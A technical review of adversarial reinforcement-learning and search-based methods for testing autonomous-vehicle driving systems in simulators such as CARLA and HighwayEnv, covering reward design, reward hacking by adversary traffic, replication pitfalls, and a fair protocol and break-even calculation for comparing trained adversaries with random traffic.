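Without the collision term, an adversary may do best by driving close to the ego vehicle and never touching it. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) gave their adversary a closeness reward at every step in which its distance d from the ego vehicle was below a safe distance:

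(d_safe − d) / d_safe

With both vehicles travelling at 30 m/s, Humeniuk and colleagues' formula gives a safe distance of 11 metres. An adversary that stays 8 metres ahead, measured between the vehicles' centres, collects about 11 points over a full run of 40 steps. A collision ends the run, so the bonus for causing one has to exceed the points the adversary would collect by continuing. They set the bonus at 30 points, which is enough. With a bonus of 5, the adversary would have scored more by staying close ahead without colliding.

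In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a lead vehicle to make the ego vehicle hit it from behind. The reward at each step was one divided by the time gap between them in seconds, capped at 100, so it rose steeply as the gap shrank. The adversary received 0.5 per step at the ego vehicle's target gap of two seconds and 20 at a gap of 0.05 seconds.

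If the violation term is missing, the easiest way to cause a collision is usually to ram the ego vehicle. Humeniuk and colleagues award the 30 points only if the adversary left the ego vehicle a safe distance, and otherwise deduct a fifth of a point for every metre short of that distance. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) describes a penalty for leaving the road and another for driving slower than 1 m/s, which discourages the adversary from parking in the way. At low intensity, the adversary also loses one point for a collision, so it learns to put pressure on the ego vehicle without contact, while at higher intensity it gains one point for a collision.

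### A hundred adversaries for one lane change

*Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to a single manoeuvre in CARLA. The ego vehicle had 300 metres and 30 seconds to move one lane to the left. One adversary drove ahead of it in its starting lane, and two drove in the target lane, one ahead of the gap and one behind. A single network controlled the throttle and brakes of all three adversaries, so they could coordinate, but they could not change lanes.

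Chen and colleagues tested two ego systems. One used a rule to judge whether a gap was large enough, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to start a lane change. Both succeeded in more than 99% of runs in naturalistic traffic.

The adversaries' reward was

r_adv = −r_ego + β · r_rule

The ego vehicle's score, r_ego, was 100 for completing the lane change, −50 for a collision, and otherwise a tenth of its speed at each step. The rule term was −50 when an adversary broke a traffic law, and the setting β determined how much this penalty counted. The table shows the adversaries' reward at the step where each outcome occurs.

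| Outcome | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle completes the lane change | −100 | −100 |
| Ego vehicle is at a standstill | 0 | 0 |
| Collision, adversaries obey the law | +50 | +50 |
| Collision, an adversary breaks the law | 0 | +45 |

With β at 0.1, an illegal crash earns nearly as much reward as a legal one, and the rear adversary learned to accelerate suddenly into the ego vehicle. Chen and colleagues set β to 1 because ramming the ego vehicle then earns no more reward than leaving it stuck.

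The adversaries affected the two systems very differently. The learned system crashed in 90.6% of runs, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its having trained only in naturalistic traffic, so that it met situations it had never seen. The rule-based system rarely crashed, and the adversaries mostly blocked it instead. The two in front held it back while the one behind closed the gap, and it completed only 7.1% of its lane changes. This low completion rate is weak evidence of a fault, because a car that stays in its lane when three others have coordinated to leave no gap is arguably driving correctly.

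A single adversary would have found only one of the possible strategies, because training reinforces whatever has already worked. If the first rewarding runs involve the front car braking, the next update makes braking more likely, and the adversary has fewer chances to learn that the rear car could close the gap instead. Training then ends at a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves, even if a completely different one would work just as well.

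Researchers normally add random actions during training to help a network escape local optima. Chen and colleagues wanted to collect local optima, so they left the random actions out. They trained 100 adversaries against each ego system, starting each adversary from different random network weights and letting it settle on the nearest strategy.

Many of the 100 adversaries ended up behaving in much the same way, so Chen and colleagues sorted them. They compared the adversaries' behaviour rather than their networks, because two networks with very different weights can drive alike. They ran each adversary many times and recorded how often each situation occurred, defining a situation by the distances between the vehicles, their speeds, and the ego vehicle's angle and position in the lane. They then measured the difference between two of these distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,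 which is zero when the distributions are identical.

A clustering method called DP-Means then put each adversary into the nearest group, or started a new group if the nearest was further away than a threshold λ. The tester does not have to set the number of groups beforehand, but Chen and colleagues derived λ from a rough guess of that number, so the count of failure modes partly reflects the guess.

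### Choosing the kinds of accident first

Training many adversaries in the hope that they differ takes a lot of computation. In *AED*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose the types of accident first, then trained adversaries for each. Their experiments in HighwayEnv covered three types: collisions while the ego vehicle changes lanes to the left, collisions while it changes lanes to the right, and rear-end collisions.

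For each kind, a language model (GPT-4o) writes a description, including when the ego vehicle is to blame, and several candidate reward functions as code (six in the worked example). Qiu and colleagues trained adversaries with each candidate, and a person watched videos of the results and picked the best. The chosen reward for left lane changes checks that the ego vehicle was moving left, limits how sharply the adversaries may steer and accelerate, and assesses which vehicle caused the crash.

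Even the best reward mostly produced the wrong accidents. With three adversaries against a learned driving policy, 36.67% of the recorded runs contained the intended collision, 1% contained a rear-end collision, and 62.33% contained accidents for which the ego vehicle was not responsible. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a second model on pairs of runs, one with the intended accident and one without. If the model gives the two runs total scores of R₁ and R₂, the probability that it prefers the first is

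e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A difference of two points gives a probability of 88%. Training raises this probability for the intended accidents. Adding the model's judgement to the reward and retraining the adversaries raised the share of intended accidents to 88.89%.

On the motorway, the final adversaries caused the left-hand accident in 89% to 100% of runs, depending on the ego vehicle's policy and the number of adversaries. Rear-end accidents were harder to cause, occurring in 31% to 96% of runs. In a roundabout, no combination of policy and number of adversaries caused accidents in more than 25% of runs, so the method's success depends heavily on the road.

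Qiu and colleagues also compared AED with VDARS, an earlier method with one handwritten reward. In three rounds of training, VDARS typically found one or two of the three kinds of accident, while AED found all or nearly all of them. The comparison favours AED because it had a separate reward for each kind, while VDARS used the same reward every time. Still, it shows that separate rewards prevent the adversaries from all converging on one kind of accident. They also limit the search, because an accident that neither the language model nor the researchers thought of earns no reward, whereas Chen and colleagues' clusters could contain one.

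### Staying close to the physical limit

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary to cause crashes that the ego vehicle could physically have avoided. At every step, a small network estimates the risk φ, which is how close the ego vehicle is to crashing. The program also calculates the feasibility σ, which is at least zero as long as some combination of braking and steering could still prevent a collision. Training maximises φ while keeping σ above a threshold ε.

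If the two goals were combined in a weighted sum, many harmless moments earlier in the run could outweigh a few impossible ones just before the crash. ScenePilot therefore switches between the goals. If σ is below a threshold at the current step or the next, the update uses only σ, and otherwise it uses only φ. The threshold changes every 100 runs, moving through eight levels from near zero to 0.35. In the training runs that Ruan and colleagues report, the collision rate was about 38% with thresholds below 0.1, 7% between 0.3 and 0.35, and zero at 0.35. The failures were therefore concentrated close to the physical limit.

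Collisions are too rare to train the risk network quickly, so Ruan and colleagues add a signal for getting closer:

γF(s′) − F(s)

The closeness term at each step is γF(s_{t+1}) − F(s_t), where F is inversely proportional to the distance between the vehicles. When these terms are summed over T steps, discounted by γ per step, neighbouring terms cancel and only γᵀF(s_T) − F(s₀) remains. Approaching and backing off again therefore adds nothing. An adversary with this kind of term would also gain nothing by tailgating, although it could under the per-step reward in *Dynasto*.

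The two signals worked better together than either did alone. In a right-turn scenario, the collision rate was 12% with the risk signal alone, 74% with the feasibility signal alone and 91% with both. The version with both also covered about twice as many combinations of risk and feasibility as either alone.

On SafeBench, a set of eight traffic situations in CARLA with ten routes each, ScenePilot reached an average collision rate of 89.3%, against 83.1% for the best earlier method. This is less impressive given that Ruan and colleagues trained for 3,000 runs on each route and replayed only the ten most dangerous. The three ego systems also received only four inputs: the distance to the next waypoint, their speed, their rate of turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. A system that cannot detect a car approaching from the side may crash often even against a mediocre adversary. Training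 took about 15 hours per situation on a server with two graphics cards.

They also tested whether the adversary still worked in busy traffic. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, they added 30 and then 50 ordinary vehicles driven by CARLA's Traffic Manager, without retraining the adversary. The collision rate was 89% without the extra vehicles and 91% with either 30 or 50 of them, so the adversary does not need an empty road. The test is weaker evidence about whether ordinary traffic helps expose failures, because a rate of 89% leaves little room for an increase and the collision count does not distinguish new kinds of failure from old ones.

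### Altering recorded traffic

Some methods start from recordings of real traffic and add or redirect a vehicle. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) works backwards from the crash, using nine-second recordings published by Waymo. One network estimates the likely positions and speeds of vehicles on each short stretch of lane. The program picks the moment when the likely speeds around the target vehicle vary most, places a new vehicle in the most probable spot nearby and moves it until the two touch. A second network then reconstructs, in half-second steps, how the new vehicle could have got there.

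Kim and Choi's method, which inserts a vehicle at a carefully chosen position and works backwards to generate its path, produced a collision from 74.1% of the recordings. Two methods that redirect a vehicle already in the recording did so from only about 9%, because there is often no suitable vehicle nearby. Adv-BMT also inserts a vehicle and works backwards, but places it at random. The inserted vehicle crossed the edge of the road in 62.3% of Adv-BMT's results, compared with 10.2% of Kim and Choi's. When Kim and Choi combined random placement with their own path generator, the figure was still 51.8%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the position carefully.

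Every usable scenario ends in a collision, but only because the target vehicle follows its recorded path. In *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), collisions were much less frequent when the ego vehicle could react. The method, which selects paths for vehicles already in the recording, caused a collision in 92.6% of scenarios when the ego vehicle replayed its recording, and in 39% when a reactive learned policy drove it. For CAT, an earlier method, the rate fell from 91% to 30%.

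Wang and colleagues retry an attack when the ego vehicle escapes it. The program targets the vehicle's evasive path and adjusts the attack to the type of escape, for example by delaying the danger if the vehicle braked early. Up to five retries raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the ego vehicle's controller. As in reinforcement learning, each new attempt uses the ego vehicle's last response, but the method changes one scenario at a time and does not train a general adversary.

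### How the training goes wrong

The adversary maximises the reward as written, which may not be what the tester wanted. This is called reward hacking. Examples include the accidents in AED that were not the ego vehicle's fault and the rear-ending that Kulkarni and colleagues' adversary learned first. A tester who looks only at a rising reward curve will not notice the problem, so it helps to watch some of the collisions early in training.

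Forbidding one kind of implausible driving can encourage another. Without constraints, 58.8% of Wang and colleagues' attacks exceeded the acceleration limit. Enforcing only the traffic rules raised this to 89.8%, because the program produced violent manoeuvres that were still legal. Adding physical limits reduced it to 13%. The attacks succeeded 96.2% of the time without constraints and 92.4% of the time with both sets of constraints, so most of the implausible driving was unnecessary.

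An adversary that collapses onto one failure mode is harder to detect, because it keeps producing collisions. Kuutti and colleagues found that each training run converged on a single behaviour, but that this behaviour could differ greatly between runs. In one run, the lead vehicle repeatedly sped up and slowed down, then braked fully once the ego vehicle accelerated hard towards it. In another, it slowed right down, accelerated to its top speed, waited for the ego vehicle to catch up and then braked.

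Both behaviours exploited the same fault in the ego vehicle, which had learned by imitation. It kept accelerating whenever the gap to the car ahead was longer than two seconds, even if that car was already braking. Counting the adversary's strategies would therefore overstate the number of faults.

Humeniuk and colleagues get more varied failures from an adversary that has already collapsed. They record the actions that led to each valid failure and replay them from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates, chooses these starting conditions. With the same number of simulations, this method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. Clustering then grouped the roughly 200 failures for each ego system into about 12 patterns.

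Adversaries also tend to work best against the ego vehicle they trained with. Kulkarni and colleagues alternated between training the adversary and retraining the ego vehicle for five rounds. In the simplest setup, the fourth adversary caused a crash in 70% of runs against the ego vehicle it trained with, but in only 17% against either the previous or the next version of that vehicle. The final ego vehicle crashed in 20% of runs against the latest adversary and in 58% to 62% against the four older ones.

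This matters when a tester uses an adversary to check a software update. A fall from 70% to 17% may mean only that the new version fails in a different way. The tester has to train a new adversary against each version, but then the two versions no longer face the same traffic.

A high collision rate can also come from a weak ego vehicle. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn scenarios with CARLA's Autopilot as the ego vehicle. Autopilot crashed in 11% of them. One simple learned policy crashed in 88%, even though the adversary had never trained against it.

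Kuutti and colleagues also tested an ego vehicle that had learned by reinforcement learning. They gave the adversary four different speed ranges and trained it for 12,500 runs in each, in sessions of 2,500. The adversary caused no collisions in the two ranges with a top speed of 30 m/s. In the range from 17 to 35 m/s, the first collision came after 2,451 runs on average, near the end of a session. The rule of three does not apply to the sessions without collisions, because the runs are not independent draws from one distribution. The ego vehicle may be safe in those speed ranges, or the adversary may have settled early on a harmless strategy.

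### Where the first collisions come from

An adversary rewarded only for collisions cannot learn anything until it has caused one. Its network's estimates are meaningless at the start, so the first crash usually happens by chance. Under a common rule, which Kulkarni and colleagues use, the adversary takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate (this ε is unrelated to the threshold in ScenePilot). Trainers usually start with ε close to 1 and lower it gradually, so the adversary begins as randomised traffic.

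Whether this training works depends on how often random driving causes a crash. If one run in 1,000 ends in a collision, 2,500 runs have a 92% chance of including at least one. At one in 100,000, the chance falls to 2.5%, and all the estimates will probably still be zero at the end. Adding a reward term for closeness helps because random near misses then earn some reward too, and the adversary can learn from them.

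The choice of actions also matters, because small steering movements mostly cancel out when drawn at random. Humeniuk and colleagues' adversary instead has five commands: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down and carry on. A random draw is a lane change two times out of five, and the sequence "speed up, change lane left, slow down" has a probability of 1/125.

Random draws enter the training in other places too. Kulkarni and colleagues randomise the starting position, Kuutti and colleagues randomise the road surface's grip for each run, and Chen and colleagues rely on random initial network weights for variety. The adversary can learn only from situations that these draws and its own actions produce. Domain randomisation is therefore part of the adversarial method as well as an alternative to it, and badly chosen ranges for the random draws weaken both methods.

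It makes sense to run randomised traffic before training the adversary. If several thousand runs produce some collisions, a reward for collisions may be enough. The tester can also put the recorded steps into the adversary's memory, since Q-learning can learn from actions that another driver chose. If the runs produce no collisions, the reward needs a closeness term or the starting positions need to be more dangerous. The computing time for these runs counts towards the adversary's budget when a tester compares the adversary with randomised traffic.

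## Comparing random with adversarial traffic

If a trained adversary causes collisions in 95% of runs, the tester still needs to know how often random traffic would cause them on the same road. Researchers often compare the two, and Song and colleagues found that several of the studies they surveyed used random generation as the baseline. Trained traffic clearly outperformed random traffic in some experiments and did no better in others. One reported advantage disappeared when another team counted collisions the same way for both methods.

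### One car ahead on a two-lane road

Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, used a two-lane road in HighwayEnv with one background vehicle, which started ahead of the ego vehicle. They trained a network by reinforcement learning to serve as the ego vehicle's policy. Once a second, the policy chose one of the same five commands that Humeniuk and colleagues gave their adversary, such as changing lane or slowing down. A run counted as a failure if the cars collided and as a success if 30 seconds passed or the ego vehicle overtook the other car. Ending the run once the ego vehicle was ahead prevented the adversary from learning to hit it from behind.

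They tested three ways of controlling the car ahead, in batches of 2,000 runs:

| Control of the car ahead | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| IDM | about 1% |
| One of the five commands at random, every second | 39% |
| Trained adversary | 95% |

The 1% failure rate is an average over ten separately trained ego vehicles. Nearly all of it comes from one vehicle that failed in 9% of its runs, while eight of the other nine had rates that round to zero. The rest of the experiment used the vehicle with the lowest rate, whose failure rate behind an IDM car was practically zero.

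The random car shows that training produced only part of the rise from zero to 95%, since a car that picks its commands by chance reaches 39%. It probably did so well partly because every command was a complete manoeuvre, so its random choices cancelled each other out less than small steering movements do.

The starting positions may also explain much of the 39%. Doreste and colleagues report that the cars began 0.5 to 2 metres apart, in random lanes and at random speeds. If the ego vehicle is 2 metres behind the other car and 5 m/s faster, it has 0.4 seconds to avoid a crash, but its policy chooses an action only once a second.

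Gaps this short should have caused many crashes behind the IDM car too, if those tests used the same starting positions. The adversary's collisions also came about three seconds into a run on average, which is late for cars that start so close together. One possible explanation is that the published values are spacing factors rather than metres. HighwayEnv's function for placing vehicles multiplies such a factor by a distance that grows with speed. On a two-lane road at 25 m/s, factors of 0.5 to 2 give spacings of roughly 14 to 58 metres. Anyone using the 39% as a benchmark should first measure the starting gaps in the simulator.

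The difference between the random car and the adversary is far too large to be due to chance. Doreste and colleagues trained ten adversaries, and even the weakest caused collisions in 90% of runs, while the random car's collision rate stayed between 38% and 41%. But the comparison leaves out the 2,000 runs used to train each adversary. Each adversary also started as a copy of the ego vehicle's network, so it could already drive. A tester without access to that network would have to train an adversary from scratch, which would probably take longer.

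They describe two patterns among the adversary's collisions. In one, both cars change lanes at the same moment and the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead. In the other, the ego vehicle keeps its lane and the adversary moves into it. In both cases the ego vehicle does not slow down in time.

Doreste and colleagues then retrained the ego vehicle against the most effective adversary, and its failure rate fell to zero in all ten repetitions. It had learned to slow to 20 m/s, the lowest speed in this set-up, and stay behind the adversary for the full 30 seconds. The two cars never met because they were travelling at the same speed. However, the vehicle had stopped overtaking, which a test that counts only collisions would not detect. The adversary did not learn during the retraining, so the zero failure rate applies only to that adversary. Kulkarni and colleagues found with their alternating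 training that a retrained vehicle can still be vulnerable to other adversaries.

### The same vehicles under a stricter count

Humeniuk and colleagues retested two ego vehicles from the same project under different rules. The cars started about 32 to 80 metres apart, both at 25 m/s. A collision counted only if the adversary had left the ego vehicle a safe distance before manoeuvring. They also discarded near-duplicate collisions, which they identified by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before impact. They gave each method 4,000 runs, including any training, and repeated every test at least ten times.

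Under these rules, a genetic algorithm found more valid failures than either random commands or the adversary from Doreste and colleagues. It was a much simpler method than the adversary, which could react to the ego vehicle. The algorithm wrote a fixed list of commands before each run, and the background vehicle followed it whatever the ego vehicle did. Humeniuk and colleagues think the adversary did worse because its reward treats all collisions alike, so it also seeks collisions that the stricter count rejects. When they trained a new adversary with a reward for valid collisions only, it beat the genetic algorithm.

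They also compared genetic search with random drawing in a narrower role, choosing the starting positions and speeds from which to replay manoeuvres that had already caused a failure. For one of the two ego vehicles, genetic search found 31% more failures than random drawing. But when they grouped the failures into patterns, the difference was only about 10% and not statistically significant. Random drawing was therefore about as good at finding new kinds of failure, even though it found fewer examples of each.

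### How the collision detector decided a result

In 2023, Haq, Shin and Briand presented MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning to test a driving system in CARLA. They reported that it found more violations than random testing, but Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment and could not confirm the result.

Haq and colleagues tested an ego vehicle driven by TransFuser, a system that combines camera and lidar data and had topped CARLA's public leaderboard when they ran their tests. It drove three short routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. The testing software controlled a car ahead, a pedestrian and the weather. The ego vehicle had to meet six requirements: stay in its lane, avoid the car ahead, avoid the pedestrian, avoid fixed objects, finish the route in time and obey the traffic rules.

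Giamattei and colleagues found a switch in the published code that the instructions did not originally mention. One setting uses CARLA's collision and lane sensors. The default setting only calculates the distance between objects and records a collision when that distance reaches zero. In most real collisions, the calculated distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the program did not count them for random testing. MORLOT did not have this problem because its own code set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor detected contact.

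They ran random testing with the switch in both positions. They tested each method in 20 four-hour sessions on each route. The table gives the average number of violations per session.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the default setting, MORLOT appears to find three to five times as many violations as random testing, which matches the original result. With the sensors on for both, they find practically the same number. The fault is clearest in collisions with the car ahead. On the left turn, random testing caused 9.2 per session, but the distance-only detector recorded none.

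Twenty sessions can rule out a large advantage for MORLOT but not a small one. If violations are independent, a count's variance is about equal to its average. On the straight route, the standard error of the difference between the two methods is then √((6.15 + 6.20)/20), or about 0.8. MORLOT could therefore have had a true advantage of about 1.5 violations per session, a quarter of the average, without the difference being detected. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because violations often come in pairs, such as leaving the lane and hitting the car ahead.

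Giamattei and colleagues also worked out why MORLOT had learned so little. It stores what it learns in tables, with one row for each state of the simulation. A state consists of 19 numbers, including exact positions and speeds, and MORLOT treats two states as the same only if all the numbers match. The tables grew by nearly one row per step, so the program hardly ever returned to a state it had learned something about.

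The way MORLOT chose its goals made this worse. At each step, it works on the unmet goal with the highest current reward. It soon caused the easy violations, then spent the rest of its four hours trying to make the ego vehicle hit a fixed object. The reward for that goal was high because fixed objects are often close to the road, but no method caused such a collision in any session.

### A redesigned learner on the same routes

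Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the tables with a neural network, which can treat similar states alike, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision between the ego vehicle and the car ahead. They compared it with random testing in another 20 four-hour sessions per route. The four hours included training, so both methods had the same amount of time.

On the straight road and the right turn, the new learner caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. On the straight road, its first collision came about an hour earlier on average. The two methods performed alike for roughly the first 50 minutes, because the learner was still choosing most of its actions at random. But on the left turn, it caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing.

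The layout of the routes explains this. On all three, the ego vehicle failed in the same situation, when the car ahead stopped partly in the lane. Usually, that car had hit a roadside obstacle and its tail was still in the lane.

On the left turn, an obstacle stands at the start of the bend, straight ahead of the starting point, so a car that drives straight on will hit it. The main weakness of random control is that its steering commands cancel out, but here that was an advantage because it kept the car driving mostly straight.

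The learner did worse here because of its reward. At every step it received one divided by its distance to the ego vehicle, and it received a million points for a collision. Collisions were rare, so it learned mainly to get closer. On the straight road and the right turn, steering closer to the ego vehicle also took it into the obstacles on the right, so it collected both rewards. On the left turn, steering closer took it away from the obstacle that would have caused a crash.

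The doubled collision count on two routes is good evidence that the learner had learned something, but weaker evidence that it is more useful to an engineer, because nearly all the collisions came from one fault that random testing had also found.

### Genetic search and systematic coverage

Some methods choose the parameters of each run more carefully than random drawing does but, unlike a trained adversary, do not control the traffic while it moves. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies two of these methods to two prototypes of an automatic emergency-braking system. The scenarios contained up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, with parameter ranges taken from the tests of Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates the safety of new cars.

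A genetic algorithm searched for runs with a short time to collision. Combinatorial testing picks a set of runs in which every combination of values for any two parameters occurs at least once. Covering all these combinations took 978 runs, so Klück and colleagues also used 978 runs for random testing and roughly the same number for the genetic algorithm. They repeated the random and genetic tests ten times but ran the combinatorial test once, because it has no random element in this set-up.

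They also sorted the collisions into five types: collisions with the vehicle ahead, and front and side collisions with each of the two pedestrians. "Front" and "side" refer to the part of the pedestrian that the car struck. The averages below come from their results for the individual test sets.

| Method | Collisions, system 1 | Types found, system 1 | Collisions, system 2 | Types found, system 2 |
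|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39 | 2.8 of 5 | 34 | 3.1 of 5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 198 | 3.3 of 5 | 397 | 3.4 of 5 |
| Combinatorial, all pairs | 36 | 4 of 5 | 77 | 5 of 5 |

The genetic algorithm caused five times as many collisions as random testing on the first system and almost twelve times as many on the second, but it found only slightly more types of collision. Combinatorial testing caused fewer collisions than random testing on the first system but found more types than the average genetic or random set. A tester who wants a list of things to repair might well prefer combinatorial testing, even though the genetic algorithm would be the choice based on the number of collisions alone.

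The genetic algorithm could even miss one type of collision because it was so successful at finding another. The first system had particular trouble with a pedestrian who crossed from the right, sometimes from behind parked cars. The algorithm found these collisions early and concentrated on them. Frontal collisions with the other pedestrian, who crossed from the left, appeared in only three of its ten test sets, compared with five of the ten random sets.

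Its results also varied widely between repetitions. On the second system, one set of about 1,000 runs contained 109 collisions and another 661. If Klück and colleagues had run the search only once, they could have reported anything from three to nineteen times the random average.

Situation coverage is another systematic method. The tester lists the kinds of situation that an ego vehicle may meet, such as combinations of weather and traffic at a junction, and generates runs for those not yet covered. In an experiment at a simulated intersection, with faults planted in the ego vehicle, the method detected them no better than random generation did. The experiment tested only one implementation, and a different list of situations might do better. The result suggests that a sensible list is not enough by itself if random draws already reach most of the situations on it.

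Guided search can still be worthwhile when only a few test runs are possible. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, had only 200 runs of about ten seconds each. They tested Baidu's Apollo driving system with a pedestrian crossing the road, and varied the pedestrian's path and speed, the weather and the time of day. A genetic algorithm found twice as many collisions as random testing. The parameters of its failed runs also varied more, with an average distance between runs of 4.1 to 4.7 on a common scale, compared with 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing.

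Many of those collisions did not happen again in repeat runs with the same settings, mainly because Apollo does not always respond the same way to the same input. This affects both methods, but a collision that was partly luck can also mislead a search that builds on its best results. Random testing avoids this second problem because it does not use earlier results.

### Learned traffic against other methods in 2025 and 2026

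Which method performs better can depend on whether they are compared by number of simulations or by computing time. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared a trained adversary with the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues had used to make their motorway traffic more dangerous. The adversary drove ahead of several other vehicles and had to make them crash into each other without getting into danger itself. The two scenarios were a platoon in a single lane and a road with several lanes. They report averages over four repetitions of 1,000 simulations, and the time each simulation took. The last column is calculated from those two figures.

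| Scenario | Method | Failures per 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Platoon | Trained adversary | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Several lanes | Trained adversary | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

On the multi-lane road, the trained adversary found 31% more failures for the same number of simulations, but the cross-entropy method found two and a half times as many for the same computing time. In the platoon, the cross-entropy method was well ahead on both measures. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it worked from a template of manoeuvres that suited the platoon, whereas the adversary had to discover its own from lidar data and direct control of steering and acceleration.

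On the road with several lanes, the adversary's crashes also scored higher for severity, on a measure that combines impact speed, braking and the distance between the vehicles. Measures of how much of the range of possible failures each method covered were mixed on that road. They slightly favoured the adversary in the platoon, although it had found far fewer failures there. Because the comparison has no purely random baseline, it cannot show how much either method improved on chance.

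Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off between two learned methods in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested a driving system in CARLA on six roads and tried to make it break several requirements at once, for example by colliding and also failing to complete its route. One learner added the rewards for the different requirements together with equal weights, while the other kept them separate and varied their importance during training. Keeping the rewards separate tended to produce more violations and consistently covered a wider range of scenarios, but adding them together produced more severe violations. A comparison on a single measure can therefore favour either learner.

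Some of the largest reported advantages over random traffic are in measures other than collisions. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) reports that a learned policy reached at least one "reviewable" state in 99.83% of runs, against 5.17% for random sampling, averaged over five seeds. A reviewable state is one that meets a criterion for closer inspection. A tester would still have to inspect these states to learn how many involve a fault in the ego vehicle.

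The time needed for training is also easy to overlook. In *DeepQTest*, Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to change the traffic and weather around Apollo on four roads, with 20 repetitions. Their method caused more collisions than either random changes or a greedy method that always takes the action with the best immediate result. It took 10.57 seconds on average to produce a realistic collision, excluding the time spent training twelve models, one for each combination of three reward functions and four weather conditions.

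### A fair protocol

Most of these problems are avoidable if the tester fixes the rules before either method starts.

| What to keep equal | How to do it |
|---|---|
| Failure detector | Run one checker over the logs of both methods after the test |
| Starting states | Draw one numbered list of positions, lanes and speeds, and give both methods the same list |
| Permitted actions | Give the random vehicle the adversary's commands and let it decide equally often |
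| Budget | Count every run, including training, tuning and discarded attempts, and also report computing time |
| Repetitions | Repeat each method with at least ten seeds, and train a new adversary for each |
| Duplicates | Group the failures of both methods together, without showing which method found them |

Staging collisions by hand is a good way to check the detector. Ten crashes of different kinds, such as a rear-end impact, a sideswipe and a slow scrape, would probably have revealed the flaws in the distance-only detector within minutes.

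If one of the methods searches for good starting states itself, a fixed list of starting states would prevent that search. The tester should instead give both methods the same ranges and let random testing draw from all of them. Otherwise random testing has to work from ordinary starts while the other method looks for dangerous ones.

The comparison can still be unfair when the learner and the random driver have identical actions. If the commands are tiny steering movements, only the learner can combine many of them into a manoeuvre. A second random baseline that holds each command for a second or two takes little effort to add, and it shows how much of the learner's advantage comes from holding a manoeuvre. If the learner beats the first baseline but not the second, the tester can skip training.

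The number of repetitions limits how strong a conclusion the tester can draw. Testers often use the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the results of both methods together and calculates how often chance alone would separate them at least as well. Suppose every repetition with the adversary beats every repetition with random traffic. With three repetitions of each, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the methods, and two of them separate the methods completely (one in each direction). The probability of complete separation by chance is therefore 2/20, or 10%, so three repetitions can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the difference is. With four repetitions of each, the probability falls to 2/70, about 3%, and with ten it is about one in 92,000.

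The repetitions must repeat the training as well as the test runs. If a tester trains one adversary and runs it with ten seeds, the results show how consistent that adversary is, but not whether a second training would produce an equally good one. Picking the best of several adversaries is acceptable if the budget includes all of them and the tester measures the chosen one in fresh runs. The result that led to its selection is partly luck, so reporting that result would exaggerate the adversary's strength.

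The most informative plot shows the number of distinct failure modes found against the number of runs. The adversary's curve should begin at its first training run, because the ego vehicle was already the version under test and failures during training therefore count. If the curves cross, the better method depends on whether the number of runs available falls below or above the crossing point. A second plot against computing time is useful when one method is slower per run.

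The tester should also replay each failure several times, particularly with a driving system like Apollo that does not respond identically each time. A collision that recurs in nine replays out of ten is much easier to investigate than one that recurs in only one. Reporting repeatable and rarely repeated collisions separately prevents a method from being rated highly for many accidents that nobody can reproduce.

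### When training pays for itself

Suppose random traffic causes a collision in a share r of runs and the trained adversary in a share a, after T runs of training. To collect k collisions, the tester needs on average

random: k / r runs

adversary: T + k / a runs

The two costs are equal when

k = T · r · a / (a − r)

The figures from Doreste and colleagues are T = 2,000, r = 0.39 and a = 0.95, which give k ≈ 1,320. Random traffic therefore needs fewer runs until the tester wants about 1,300 collisions, which would take about 3,400 random runs. The table shows how this break-even point moves if random traffic is less effective and all else is equal.

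| Collision rate of random traffic | Collisions at the break-even point | Runs needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1,323 | 3,390 |
| 10% | 224 | 2,240 |
| 1% | 20 | 2,020 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.05% | 1 | 2,000 |

For finding a single failure, the adversary is more efficient only if random traffic produces a failure less than about once in 2,000 runs. This threshold is based on the average number of random runs needed. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure needs about 3/r random runs, where r is the fraction of random runs that produce it, so the adversary becomes more efficient once r falls below about one in 670.

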